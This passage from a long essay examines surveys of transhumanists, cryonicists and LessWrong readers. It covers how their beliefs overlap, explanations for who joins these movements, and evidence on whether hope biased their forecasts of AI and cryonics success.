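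The contrast also depends on the definition of a veteran. Across all the years, members' willingness to sign up for cryonics had a correlation of only 0.06 with their karma, a score based on other users' votes. Karma is a crude measure of experience, since half of the respondents had none and one had 15,000. The correlation also rests on incomplete data, because more than a third of the 3,920 pooled responses lacked an answer on karma, cryonics or the chance that cryonics would work.

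By 2022 few LessWrong readers seem to have thought of themselves as part of a transhumanist movement. When asked in the survey which neighbouring communities they belonged to, 74 people chose effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, and one person wrote in transhumanism. Transhumanism wasn't on the list, and more people might have chosen it if it had been, but if it had mattered much to them, more than one would probably have mentioned it.

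The same survey allows a rough check on whether people who expected a Singularity also wanted cryonics. Excluding past and absurdly distant dates, 132 people gave a year for the Singularity (the median of all the answers was about 2042). Only 61 respondents had signed up for cryonics or said they would like to. So at least 71 of the 132, more than half, expected a Singularity but did not say they wanted cryonics.

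### What cryonicists believed

Max Marty, who hosts a cryonics podcast, looked at the overlap among cryonicists by surveying 244 people involved in cryonics. *13 Surprising Things We’ve Learned About Cryonicists*, Cryonics Society's 2026 summary, dates the survey to 2020 in one place and 2022 in another. The correct date is 2022, since Marty's newsletter, The Cryosphere Press, published the first two parts of the results in May 2023 under the title "The Cryonics Survey of 2022".

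About 55 per cent of the respondents had fully signed up. The summary says that perhaps the survey's biggest finding is that "cryonics rarely exists in isolation", and reports that "large fractions" also identified as transhumanists, life-extension enthusiasts, rationalists or something close to rationalists. It gives no percentages for these groups. "Large fractions" could mean 30 per cent or 80, so the summary doesn't show whether the typical cryonicist was a transhumanist.

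In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* (Marty, 2023), about half of the respondents accepted that a mind upload, a computer simulation made by destructively scanning their brain, would be them in the ways that matter. About 45 per cent did not believe that anything non-organic could be conscious, even in principle. Marty had found that rationalists usually accept uploading, that other cryonicists tend to reject it or at least worry about it, and that each group considers the other deluded.

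The transhumanists surveyed in 2004 and 2005 seem keener on uploading, with 78 per cent willing to consider it, but the survey question presented it as the only alternative to ceasing to exist. Someone could take that chance and still doubt that the upload would be them. Even so, a movement in which half the members reject uploading does not simply share the transhumanists' beliefs.

The Astral Codex Ten survey offers some evidence on the overlap between cryonics and life extension. The 45 people who had signed up for cryonics gave themselves, on average, a 19 per cent chance of living to see longevity escape velocity, compared with 12 per cent among everyone else. They were more hopeful even though optimism about medicine weakens the case for cryonics. Most of them still thought life-extending treatments would probably come too late for them.

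Wanting a long life, on the other hand, did not reliably predict wanting cryonics. In Best's survey, 1,021 people wanted no limit on their lifespan if they could stay young and healthy, and another 237 would have chosen to die between the ages of 200 and 1,000, so 1,258 wanted to live past 200. Only 728 respondents had signed up for cryonics, intended to, were considering it or would sign up if they could afford it. At least 530 of the 1,258 therefore either had no desire for cryonics or skipped the question, and no more than 52, about 4 per cent, could have had a contract.

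### Sex, age, work, politics and religion

The members of these movements resembled one another more closely than their beliefs did.

| Survey | Men | Age | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Transhumanist Association, 2004–05 | | | 62% secular, 24% religious or spiritual |
| World Transhumanist Association, released 2008 | 90% | | |
| Best's website, 2008 | 69% | median in the thirties | 33% definitely believed in God |
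| Terasem, 2012 | 90% | 55% under 30 | 81% not religious |
| LessWrong, 2022 | 89% | mean 30 | 71% atheist and not spiritual |
| Marty's cryonics survey, 2022 | 85% | mean 43 | over half atheist |

The LessWrong figure for men refers to sex at birth. The larger 2023 LessWrong survey found almost the same proportions of men and atheists.

Cryonicists were older than the others but still decades away from needing cryopreservation. The Cryonics Society's figures on their religion are inconsistent. The summary gives the share of religious respondents as about a quarter in one passage and roughly 20 per cent in another, but it also gives the share who were non-religious "in one way or another" as nearly 90 per cent. Some cryonicists were evidently religious, but their exact share is uncertain.

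Computing was the most common field. It accounted for 59 per cent of the LessWrong respondents who gave a profession in 2022, and for about 31 per cent of the degrees in Marty's survey. In the Terasem poll, 27.8 per cent worked in computers and mathematics, and 13 per cent in the arts, design, entertainment or sport. The Brain Preservation Foundation found that people who worked with computers were more interested in cryonics than other LessWrong readers, while those in biology, neuroscience and statistics were less interested. Higher earners were, if anything, slightly less interested.

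Libertarians were far more common than in most countries' electorates, but they were never a majority. They made up 27 per cent of Terasem respondents, 34 per cent of LessWrong respondents in 2022 and 31 per cent of Marty's cryonicists. Liberals, socialists and social democrats together outnumbered them in the first two surveys. The Cryonics Society says that "cryonics leans left", but this overstates it, because libertarians were the largest single group of cryonicists. Conservatives were rare in all three surveys. Pellissier thought politics was the only important subject on which transhumanists did not largely agree.

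Attitudes to mind uploading also divided along religious lines. Hughes describes the sociologist William Bainbridge's pilot survey of 430 people, about a hundred of them transhumanists. A third of the atheists and agnostics supported uploading, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of firm believers in God, so most people in both groups did not support it.

### How volunteers inflate the overlap

Every survey described so far relied on volunteers, usually recruited through the movements' own channels. Pellissier thanks the futurist David Orban for advertising the Terasem poll to thousands of followers on three social networks, Alex Lightman for telling 5,000 Facebook friends and 3,500 subscribers, and Hughes's institute for posting an announcement. The editor Amara Angelica declined to share the link because of concerns about privacy and the survey's methods.

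Marty's survey had a similar problem. Roy advertised it on the rationalist website LessWrong, in a post titled *Great Cryonics Survey of 2022* that also offered readers half off their first year of Alcor membership. Cryonicists who had never heard of LessWrong were less likely to see the post, so the survey is weak evidence for how many cryonicists were rationalists.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a city has a million people, 10,000 of them want to live for centuries, 10,000 expect a Singularity, and the two beliefs are unrelated. Then 100 people hold both, which is 1 per cent of those who want to live for centuries. Suppose also that a website about both subjects attracts half of the people who hold both beliefs, but only one in fifty of those who hold just one. Its readers will include 50 people with both beliefs and 198 who only want to live for centuries.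 In a survey of its readers, about 20 per cent of those who want to live for centuries will also expect a Singularity, which is about twenty times the true figure for the city.

These surveys can't simply be combined into a bigger sample either, because almost half of the people who took the 2022 LessWrong survey had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey. When two surveys of overlapping readerships give similar results, the second adds less evidence than a survey of the same number of new people would.

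Surveying people outside the movement does not solve the problem if they can still choose whether to answer. *An Exploratory Survey Examining the Familiarity with and Attitudes Toward Cryonic Preservation* (Badger, 1998) recruited respondents through Tourbus, a general newsletter about the internet. The 517 respondents resembled the public much more closely, with 43 per cent women and 57 per cent Christians. But fewer than one in 150 of the newsletter's roughly 80,000 subscribers took part. Respondents agreed, on average, that cryonics was "an exciting idea" and that they intended to look into it. Subscribers who found the subject silly or distasteful probably did not click on the link. Badger acknowledges that the sample was probably unrepresentative.

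Pollsters can avoid this by choosing the sample themselves. For Theos' *Science & Religion* (2022), the polling company YouGov asked a nationally representative sample of British adults whether they would like to live forever if scientists could arrange it, and whether they would like to be frozen after death and revived centuries later. Answers to such questions can show how often the two wishes go together in the public, but they provide little information about people who have acted on them. About 4,000 people worldwide have signed up for cryonics, so a random sample of 10,000 adults would probably include none of them.

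The best available test would be for Alcor or the Cryonics Institute to survey a random sample of its own members. Both have complete membership lists, and a few hundred replies would be enough to replace "large fractions" with a useful estimate.

### Which way the overlap runs

The strongest link is that transhumanists tend to want longer lives. Around 80 per cent of respondents in both the 2004–05 survey and the Terasem poll wanted radically longer lives, although most people define transhumanism partly by the wish to overcome ageing. The reverse link must be much weaker. Many of Best's respondents wanted to live for centuries, but nothing in their answers suggests that most of them also wanted to redesign the human mind.

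Transhumanists were more divided over the Singularity. Between half and two-thirds of them accepted some version of it, depending on the poll and the wording. In the one survey that asked about both, nearly all supporters of the Singularity were transhumanists. LessWrong is a partial exception, because many of its readers expected a Singularity but apparently didn't think of transhumanism as their community.

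Cryonics had the most lopsided links with the other causes. People who had signed up for it were often interested in the others, but only about 2 to 5 per cent of the readers who answered these surveys had signed up. The 47 respondents to LessWrong's 2016 survey who had signed up were less than 2 per cent of everyone signed up worldwide. Other cryonicists no doubt read the site without taking the survey, but that figure is no evidence that most cryonicists were rationalists.

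Critics were therefore right that these beliefs occurred together far more often than they would by chance, but someone who held one did not necessarily hold the rest. A typical transhumanist of 2012 was a young man who wanted to live much longer, thought a Singularity more likely than not, and had not arranged to be frozen.

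## Why did these ideas attract the same kind of person?

The typical member in the surveys was a secular man, quite often one who worked with computers. Scholars and members have offered at least five explanations of why these causes attracted such people. Each explanation predicts something about who would join, so it can be checked against the membership figures.

### A substitute for religion

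The transhumanist sociologist James Hughes places the movement in the history of millenarianism, the expectation that a transformed world will soon replace the present order. Jewish, Christian and Buddhist prophecies promise both a just society and a better body, including lifespans of 80,000 years in one Buddhist text. Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet kept both hopes but expected science to fulfil them. On this account, longer life and the Singularity appeal to the same people because the two hopes have nearly always gone together. Hughes finds the pattern strongest among Singularitarians, and calls the Singularity Institute "messianic" because a small group there hoped to build a godlike machine that would protect humanity from a hostile one.

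Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes a narrower comparison, which he calls "apocalyptic AI". In Christian accounts of the apocalypse, this world must pass away before the saved can live in a better one. Geraci sees the same sequence in predictions that intelligent machines will replace the human species. In Hans Moravec's version, which is close to the Christian one, robots succeed humanity as our "children", and some people join them as uploads.

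*The Transhuman Heresy* (Bainbridge, 2005) explains the likeness by supply and demand. People want some things nobody can give them, above all not to die. For most of history they could only ask gods for these things, and priests gained status as go-betweens. If technology could supply a very long life, churches would lose their monopoly. Bainbridge therefore predicts that churches will try to suppress transhumanism and that devout people will dislike what it offers.

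Bainbridge tested the second prediction by giving 435 people seven short stories, each about someone with an unusual plan, such as entering cryonic suspension or having their mind scanned by a process that destroys the brain. Of those who had no doubt that God exists, 13 per cent thought cryonics was a good idea, compared with 28 per cent of everyone else. Across all seven stories, the averages were 26 and 39 per cent. But he handed out the questionnaire at a transhumanist conference, at religious colleges and at a secular university. Comparing transhumanists with students at religious colleges would produce a gap even if religion made little difference in the wider population.

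The appeal of cryonics varied more with respondents' confidence in science than with their confidence in religion. Cryonics appealed to 33 per cent of those with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community and 9 per cent of those with hardly any. The corresponding figures for organised religion were 14 and 25 per cent. Trusting science may therefore matter more to the appeal of cryonics than lacking confidence in organised religion.

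The written comments suggest another reason why believers were less keen. Some thought that God decides when people die. Others thought that a machine could not hold a soul, and one wrote that the mind is "linked to the spirit, which isn't transferable to a database". Someone who does not believe in souls has no such objection, and may be open to uploading without missing religion. A survey could separate these possibilities by comparing people who lost a faith with people who never had one. If transhumanism replaces religion, people who lost a faith should be more common among transhumanists than among other atheists.

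Members usually reply that resembling a religion does not make a claim false. People told stories about flying for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Singularitarians add that they regard the outcome as uncertain, expect it to depend on what people do, and promise believers no special reward. *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation* (Jeffrey, 2025) quotes David Wood, chair of the London Futurists, as accepting that transhumanism, like a religion, offers a comprehensive view of life and history, though without scriptures, rituals or prophets. Members are right that the resemblance does not show whether the technology will work, but it could still explain why they joined.

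Religious transhumanists are harder to reconcile with Bainbridge's view of transhumanism as a substitute for religion, because they adopted it without giving up their faith. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) reported 120 members at the end of 2010, of whom 77 per cent belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and 77 per cent believed in God. All of them supported the Transhumanist Declaration. The association had earlier compared the Singularity with the Millennium and suggested that people might have to resurrect one another.

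Jeffrey found something similar in interviews. Three people said transhumanism had helped them through a crisis of faith, and a leader of a religious transhumanist group said it had helped rebuild his or her belief. Another interviewee was fiercely anti-religious and complained that religions exist to explain "why it is good to die".

The Mormon group's existence supports Hughes's account over Bainbridge's. In Hughes's account, the hope for a transformed body and world is older than any one creed, so both believers and atheists can hold it, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to combining transhumanism with any faith. Bainbridge treats churches and transhumanists as competing suppliers, so a devout Mormon would not be expected to want both. However, the group is small and most transhumanists are secular, so it does not refute the idea that some people use transhumanism as a replacement for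 faith.

### People who already held one rejected idea

The sociologist Colin Campbell used the term "cultic milieu" for a loose social world in which people move among ideas that the mainstream rejects. Groups come and go, but the magazines, meetings and mailing lists outlast them. Someone who has accepted one rejected idea keeps coming across others through them, and has already decided that the experts can be wrong.

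If this is correct, most people should have joined through introductions and belonged to several groups. The early history fits this well, since Alcor's founders recruited at libertarian lectures and many later allies met through the L5 Society. CASTAC calls cryonics a "catchment site" for often eccentric technical projects.

CASTAC also describes how Aubrey de Grey gained allies. In 2005 *MIT Technology Review* published an editorial and an article that dismissed his claims about ageing as science fiction. Many "immortalists" wrote letters in response, having noticed that the magazine had ridiculed him without making a substantive argument. The magazine then offered a prize to any scientist who could convince an independent panel that the claims had no scientific merit, and according to CASTAC nobody succeeded. The ridicule did de Grey little harm among people who were used to it themselves,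 and Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, both cryonicists, were among those who embraced him as a fellow maverick.

The way Jeffrey found interviewees provides some incidental evidence that transhumanists still knew one another three decades after the first extropian mailing list. The study consisted of 25 video interviews in 2021 and 2022, including 14 with transhumanists and nine with outsiders who worked in technology, science or philosophy. Jeffrey asked each person to suggest others. Almost all the transhumanists did, often passing on contact details, while the outsiders suggested hardly anyone. This way of recruiting would miss anyone who held the same views alone, so it can't show how many people reached them without the network.

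A more serious problem is that rejected ideas vary widely. If rejection were the main thing these causes had in common, cryonicists should be just as interested in astrology and homeopathy. Nothing in the surveys suggests that they are, and most LessWrong readers would object to the comparison. Nearly all the ideas that attracted the same people were about using technology to extend human powers. The cultic milieu can explain how these people met, but not why they took up these ideas and ignored the rest.

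### Death in a secular age

Abou Farman, an anthropologist who has studied American cryonicists, thinks their hopes grow out of secular science. Someone who believes that the mind depends entirely on the brain cannot expect a soul to survive when the brain stops. But scientists have no agreed account of what consciousness is, so the same person cannot easily rule out that a mind could be stored, restarted or moved. Farman thinks this uncertainty encourages speculation. If he is right, these ideas should most attract the people who take a scientific view of the mind most seriously. Bainbridge's figures on confidence in science fit this prediction, and so does the large share of atheists in most of the surveys. Cryonicists still reach different conclusions about the mind, since about half of those in Max Marty's survey did not accept that an upload would be them.

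Shoffstall's dissertation also starts from death, but looks at how modern societies deal with it. Shoffstall follows the sociologists Anthony Giddens and Zygmunt Bauman, who argued that modern societies move dying people out of sight into hospitals and nursing homes. On this view, reason weakens the rituals that once helped people face death without replacing them, so individuals have to cope alone. By the 1960s many Americans were dissatisfied with this, and the hospice movement began in the same period. Shoffstall treats cryonics as another response to this lack of support. The dissertation draws on newsletters, letters, legal files and photographs from the 1960s and 1970s, many of them from Mike Darwin's private archive.

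The response took its form from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Evan Cooper, who proposed freezing the dead in 1962, the same year as Robert Ettinger, led a reading group in Washington that began in 1957. After about three years the group reached the work of Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics and predicted a second industrial revolution driven by thinking machines. If bodies and machines worked on the same principles, a sufficiently clever machine might mend a body. Ettinger wrote of "robot surgeons of the future", and Shoffstall argues that both men saw freezing mainly as a way to wait for them. Cryonics was therefore linked to machine intelligence from 1962, well before its supporters met Moravec or Marvin Minsky.

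Shoffstall calls cryonics a magical practice disguised as technology, meaning that the wish came first and borrowed science made it look achievable. He sets aside whether it could work. His description seems too harsh for later research on preserving tissue, which has produced results that other scientists can check.

If the modern treatment of death drives people to cryonics, its supporters should include the dying and the bereaved, whatever their jobs or politics. The early patients fit this description much better than the people in later surveys do. They included Dorothy Labin, who died of cancer in Beverly Hills at 51, and a six-year-old boy whose name nobody has recorded. After the Cryonics Society of New York froze Herman Greenberg, his daughter Beverly became deeply involved in the society and served for a time as its vice-president, though she never arranged to be frozen herself.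 She often spent the night in her car inside the storage building, close to his capsule. In November 1973 she left the engine running to keep warm and died of carbon monoxide poisoning.

Beverly Greenberg became involved because of her father, and a survey of people who looked forward to the Singularity would not have included her. But grief cannot explain why the later members were mostly men, since women also die and lose parents, or why so few people sign up in countries where almost everybody dies out of sight.

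### Computing, men and California

People who work with computers are used to machines that can stop, keep their data and start again. They can run the same program on different hardware, and they expect a fault to have a cause that someone can find. To them, ageing may look like accumulated damage, and uploading like a very difficult transfer of data. If this explanation is right, programmers should be more interested in these ideas than people who handle living tissue. Attitudes to cryonics among LessWrong readers followed this pattern.

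The founders of cryonics were a more mixed group. Ettinger taught physics, Cooper was an occasional student of the liberal arts who loved boats, and Curtis Henderson in New York was a lawyer. Programmers did not start cryonics, though they made up a large share of the people who took it up later. Cooper and Ettinger shared the programmers' belief that a body is a kind of machine.

Jeffrey tried to find a diverse group of interviewees but ended up mainly with white men in middle age or older, and attributes this to the shortage of women in science and engineering. That can be only part of the reason. In the 2022 survey of LessWrong readers, 59 per cent of those who gave a profession worked in computing. If all of them had been men, and the other 41 per cent had been evenly divided, about 80 per cent of the total would have been men. The survey's actual figure was 89 per cent, so men must have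 been over-represented in the other professions too, perhaps because men invited their friends, or because women who visited found few other women there.

The movement's early meeting places were in California, and much of its libertarian tone came from there, but people could arrive at similar hopes without that influence. The anthropologist Anya Bernstein found that Russian transhumanists also hope to defeat death with technology, though they draw on cosmism, an older Russian tradition, and think more about family and community than about the individual.

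### Good judgement or mere contrariness?

Many members would give a more flattering explanation, that they hold several unpopular beliefs because they are good at spotting when the majority is wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a version of this argument in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009). He began with a general tendency to hold contrarian views, which means that someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is probably more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. But some people, he argued, reject the majority view because they have examined the arguments carefully, and they should tend to be right about other disputed questions. Yudkowsky named religion, cryonics and diet as subjects on which most people were badly wrong.

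Yudkowsky proposed finding these people with a poll, though he knew of no existing poll of this kind. Researchers would ask ten thousand educated people about a long list of contrarian claims, then pick out those who correctly answered a few questions he considered settled. Three of these "slam-dunks" were that there is no God, that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, and that philosophical zombies (beings physically identical to us but without consciousness) are impossible. If the people who agreed with him on all three were unusually favourable to some other disputed claim, such as cold fusion, that claim would deserve a closer look. He left cryonics out of the test questions because it also depends on values and guesses about society.

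Readers of *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* raised several good objections. One, who had studied interpretations of quantum theory for years, replied that Yudkowsky had ignored serious alternatives to many-worlds, so the test might reward people for sharing his mistake. Another pointed out that publishing the answers would encourage people to adopt them as a badge. A third asked whether Robin Hanson was really a contrarian, since libertarian views were apparently normal in his economics department at George Mason University. Someone who shares all their friends' unusual opinions is conforming, and Yudkowsky accepted that if contrarian views were mostly local conformity of this kind, the general tendency he described would not exist.

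Holding several rejected beliefs is weak evidence of either good judgement or contrariness. If 100 of 1,000 rejected claims are true, a person who simply likes to disagree and accepts 30 per cent of them at random will accept 30 true claims and 270 false ones. A good judge who accepts 60 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones will accept 60 true claims and 90 false ones. Both hold well over a hundred unpopular beliefs, and even the good judge is wrong about most of them. However, 40 per cent of the claims the good judge accepts are true, compared with 10 per cent for the contrarian.

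A fair test therefore needs questions with checkable answers, including many on which the majority is right. Several readers of Yudkowsky's post argued in the comments about one checkable question, whether a wind-powered vehicle can travel directly downwind faster than the wind. It can, although this sounds like perpetual motion. One experienced sailor did not believe it, and said he would have noticed if boats could do the same. After a long argument he tried to prove that boats could not, but his proof showed that he was wrong. Yudkowsky had accepted the surprising answer much sooner, on the word of the mathematician Terence Tao. The sailor showed good judgement by changing his mind in response to the calculation, and Yudkowsky by knowing whom to trust, and neither needed a taste for unpopular opinions to do so.

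The membership figures give the contrarian explanation little support. In 2013 some experienced LessWrong members had signed up for cryonics, but no newcomers had. The experienced members belonged to a community whose founders recommended it, so their friends may have influenced them even if wider society did not. It is also hard to explain why biologists and neuroscientists are less interested than programmers if support for cryonics mainly reflects good judgement, since they know more about the tissue involved.

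### Which explanations can be true together?

The occupational and cultic-milieu explanations are compatible. A job in computing may make the ideas seem reasonable, and a programmer can then discover all of them through a mailing list. Farman's account is also compatible, because the belief that minds are physical processes is common among people in the relevant occupations.

Bainbridge thinks members get from technology what others get from a church, while Farman thinks they are applying a scientific view of the mind to questions that science has not settled. Both could be right about different people, but only Farman's account predicts that lifelong atheists should be just as interested as people who have lost a faith.

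The two explanations that conflict most are the cultic milieu and independent judgement. If the ideas spread through contact, people who discover one of them in isolation should usually stop there, whereas people who rely on their own judgement should find the rest themselves. James Clement could be an example of either, because he became interested through his own reading, starting with the bestseller *Life Extension*, but found Alcor through Kurzweil's newsletter. Most of the book's readers probably bought vitamins and didn't take up the other ideas.

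Explanations based on a type of person must also account for how few people joined these movements. Millions of secular men work with computers, and hardly any of them have signed up for cryonics. Temperament and training may have made someone more receptive to the ideas, but he still had to hear about them, usually from a person who already held several of them.

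## Were the enthusiasts deceiving themselves?

Critics charge that fear of death makes people believe that rescue is near, and that a group of like-minded friends then protects the belief from evidence against it. Nearly everyone wants to live, so to prove the charge a critic must show that this wish changed what the enthusiasts believed, for instance by making their forecasts too early or their estimates of success too high.

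### Two critics from outside

In *Silicon Valley is selling an ancient dream of immortality* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger traces the belief to a psychological conflict. People feel that their own death must never happen, but unlike other animals they know that it will. Metzinger calls avoiding this knowledge "mortality denial" and regards transhumanism as its latest form, after religion. He also thinks technology companies profit from this denial, because promising immortality helps sell their products.

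Metzinger's argument applies to too many people to single out transhumanists. His list of ways to cope with death includes nationalism, complacent secular humanism and the hope of writing a book that people will read for centuries. If the wish to outlast death also drives scientists and philosophers, having that wish can't show that someone's conclusions are false. Metzinger also says that everyone will disappear sooner or later. Many supporters of life extension could agree, since accidents would still kill people who did not age. They disagree with him mostly about how long death could be delayed.

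Dale Carrico, who writes the blog Amor Mundi, calls the movement a "Robot Cult" and its predictions wish-fulfilment. In a 2013 post he complained that enthusiasts answer sceptics with press releases and the claim that their technologies break no known physical law. People who rely on that claim can indeed hold on to a belief whatever the evidence, because a technology can be physically possible and still be a thousand years away. Carrico also thought debating imaginary medicine distracted people from real problems, such as the lack of clean water and basic health care.

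Unlike many critics, he made a testable forecast. He wrote that within ten years, no therapy then in development would add even five years to average adult life expectancy in the rich democracies of Europe and North America.

### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky, the charity evaluator who questioned the Singularity Institute's staff in 2011, was much more sympathetic. In a GiveWell blog post (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he explained why he still would not recommend donating to the institute.

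Part of Karnofsky's explanation was that its staff and supporters seemed to think they reasoned better than other people. He saw no good evidence for this and called the belief "wishful thinking". He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he thought they no more proved that Yudkowsky was rational than good essays about basketball would prove that their author could play. He would have been more impressed by a successful business, a major prize or a clear innovation.

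Karnofsky thought this confidence did practical damage. When outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, its supporters could conclude that the outsiders were less rational and see no reason to improve the arguments. He also suspected the institute of hiring people who already agreed with it and listening mainly to them. This version of the self-deception charge rests on people's flattering view of their own judgement, not on fear of death.

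He also had three objections to the institute's case about AI:

- Even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked a proof that a superintelligence was "Friendly", he put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
- The institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, which would be much safer.
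- He put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant at over 90 per cent.

The institute's response counts against the idea that it shut out criticism. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of Karnofsky's post and replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. Karnofsky published the post on LessWrong, where the institute recruited. But he reported that various supporters had earlier dismissed his objections as a "layman's misunderstandings".

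Karnofsky's own forecasts about AI have not done well. He had assumed that AI experts must have strong reasons not to worry, and he thought the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. After getting to know the field he decided otherwise, and said so in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016). The summary published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he helped to lead, says that his views had changed "fairly dramatically". By late 2026 the leading AI companies were selling agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and getting them to reliably do what people want had become a practical problem for those companies.

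His complaint about untested confidence still holds despite these mistakes. The institute could be right about a danger and still overrate its own abilities. In 2004 it described its design for a general AI as nearly complete, but it never built one.

### Do people predict rescue just before they die?

The Maes–Garreau law is the claim that people predict a hoped-for technology will arrive just before they would die. It comes from "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", a talk that Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave in Linz in 1993. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later described the talk in a book. Maes had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted mind uploading, and found that each predicted date matched the year that person would turn seventy.

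Nobody can check this evidence, which would otherwise be striking. According to The Technium, Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody knows how many people she included or how close the matches were.

Kevin Kelly, who writes that blog, collected a new set of predictions in 2007, this time of the Singularity. Half of them fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming the person lived to 100. Kelly named the law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, but he words it more loosely than usual, saying only that most favourable predictions will fall somewhere within the predictor's life. The predictions he collected did not meet this standard, since only half qualified, even though assuming a hundred-year life makes the test easy to pass, since a forty-year-old could name any date in the next sixty years.

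Kelly also offers an innocent explanation. People find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they place their forecasts in the part of the future they can picture.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the stricter version on forecasts of human-level AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 of these. Only 12 of those (22 per cent) put AI within five years either side of that date. An earlier blog post on the same collection, *AI timeline predictions*, had found six out of 37 (16 per cent).

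If the predicted dates had no connection with death and were spread evenly from thirty years before it to thirty years after, a ten-year window would include a sixth of them, or about nine of the 55. Twelve is slightly more, but chance could easily explain the difference. However, the test does not measure how many dates fell at some point before death, so it does not address Kelly's looser version.

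AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* applies another method to a later version of the data. If everyone expected to die at the same age and predicted that AI would arrive that year, each additional year of age would reduce the predicted time to AI by a year, and the correlation between the two would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03 per cent of the variation in predicted time.

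These results do not show that predictions of uploading were unbiased. As AI Impacts points out, a machine as intelligent as a person would not by itself save anyone's life, whereas uploading might. Fear of death should therefore distort forecasts of uploading much more than forecasts of AI. The only test of uploading forecasts is the one for which Maes did not keep the data. If hope made everyone twenty years too optimistic, whatever their age, neither of the tests on AI would detect it.

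Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern, in which 34 of the 95 dated predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A set of 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that forecasters who choose such a date get credit for working on something important, and will have moved on before anyone can prove them wrong. That motive would be self-serving, but the aim would be to protect a career rather than to calm a fear of death.

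Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and non-experts made similar forecasts, but this part of their analysis was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had probably misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and Rodney Brooks all appeared in both of the groups they compared.

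The error removes the support for that conclusion, but the lifespan test did not use the division into experts and non-experts. A smaller problem is that some people are in the data more than once, so the 55 predictions may not be independent.

In a new breakdown by Armstrong, included in Grace's post, 54 per cent of predictions by people working specifically on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. Enthusiasts therefore expected AI sooner. Hope may have influenced them, or people who already thought general AI was close may have been more likely to work on it. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner, which would be a more direct sign of wishful thinking.

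### How confident were the people who paid?

People who have paid for cryonics have the most to lose by doubting it. If they were deceiving themselves, we would expect them to give it better odds of working than anyone else does.

In LessWrong's 2012 survey, about a sixth of the veterans (over two years in the community and more than 1,000 karma) had signed up for cryonics, while none of the newcomers (under six months and no karma) had. But the veterans gave a frozen patient a 12 per cent chance of revival on average, and the newcomers 15 per cent. In 2013 the averages were 15 and 21 per cent, as *LessWrong and cryonics* reports, although the difference was only marginally significant. The survey's organiser suggested that veterans had become more willing to act on a small chance of a large reward.

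A reader, Mitchell Porter, noticed that the average for veterans combined two groups with different views. In 2013 veterans who had signed up for cryonics gave it a 26 per cent chance, while the rest gave it 12 per cent. Since 13 per cent of veterans had signed up, the weighted average is about 14 per cent, close to the reported 15. The veterans who had signed up were more confident than the newcomers.

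That weakens the defence but does not prove self-deception, because people who think a product is more likely to work have a better reason to buy it. The analysis also found that estimates varied less among people with more karma and seemed to settle at around 12 per cent. If the community had been talking its members into cryonics, the estimates should have risen with karma.

Ten years later the pattern was different. *Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with interest in pursuing cryonics* gives these medians from the 2023 survey:

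| Attitude to cryonics | Median estimate that it will work |
|---|---|
| Signed up | 17.5% |
| Wanted to, but putting it off | 30% |
| Considering it | 10% |
| Not interested | 5% |

People who had signed up for cryonics were less hopeful than those who kept postponing it. One reader thought age might explain the gap, since young people have less money, less urgency and more time for the technology to improve. Only 24 respondents had signed up, so a few different answers could have moved their median a good deal, but an earlier LessWrong survey had a similar result. In that survey, the 36 people who had signed up gave an average chance of 21 per cent, compared with 27 per cent among those considering it, and 39 per cent of those who had signed up put the chance below one in ten.

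These estimates could still be too high. In the survey of neuroscientists by Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues, the median estimate was a 41 per cent chance that a brain preserved by the best-tested method would keep enough information for at least some memories to be decoded. The respondents disagreed, however. *How likely is brain preservation to work?*, an essay by one of the team, reports two peaks in the answers, one of them near 10 per cent.

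*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* asked 334 American doctors a similar question. For a hypothetical patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with the brain intact down to the synapses, their median estimate of the chance that enough information would remain was 25.5 per cent. Gizmodo reports that all three researchers behind the survey work in cryonics.

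Neither group was estimating the chance that anyone would revive the patient. A 17.5 per cent chance of revival requires a 69 per cent chance that everything after the preservation goes well if the doctors are right, or 43 per cent if the neuroscientists are. LessWrong's question is also about the average patient, whose preservation is usually much worse than the doctors imagined, although respondents are told to assume that no global catastrophe destroys civilisation.

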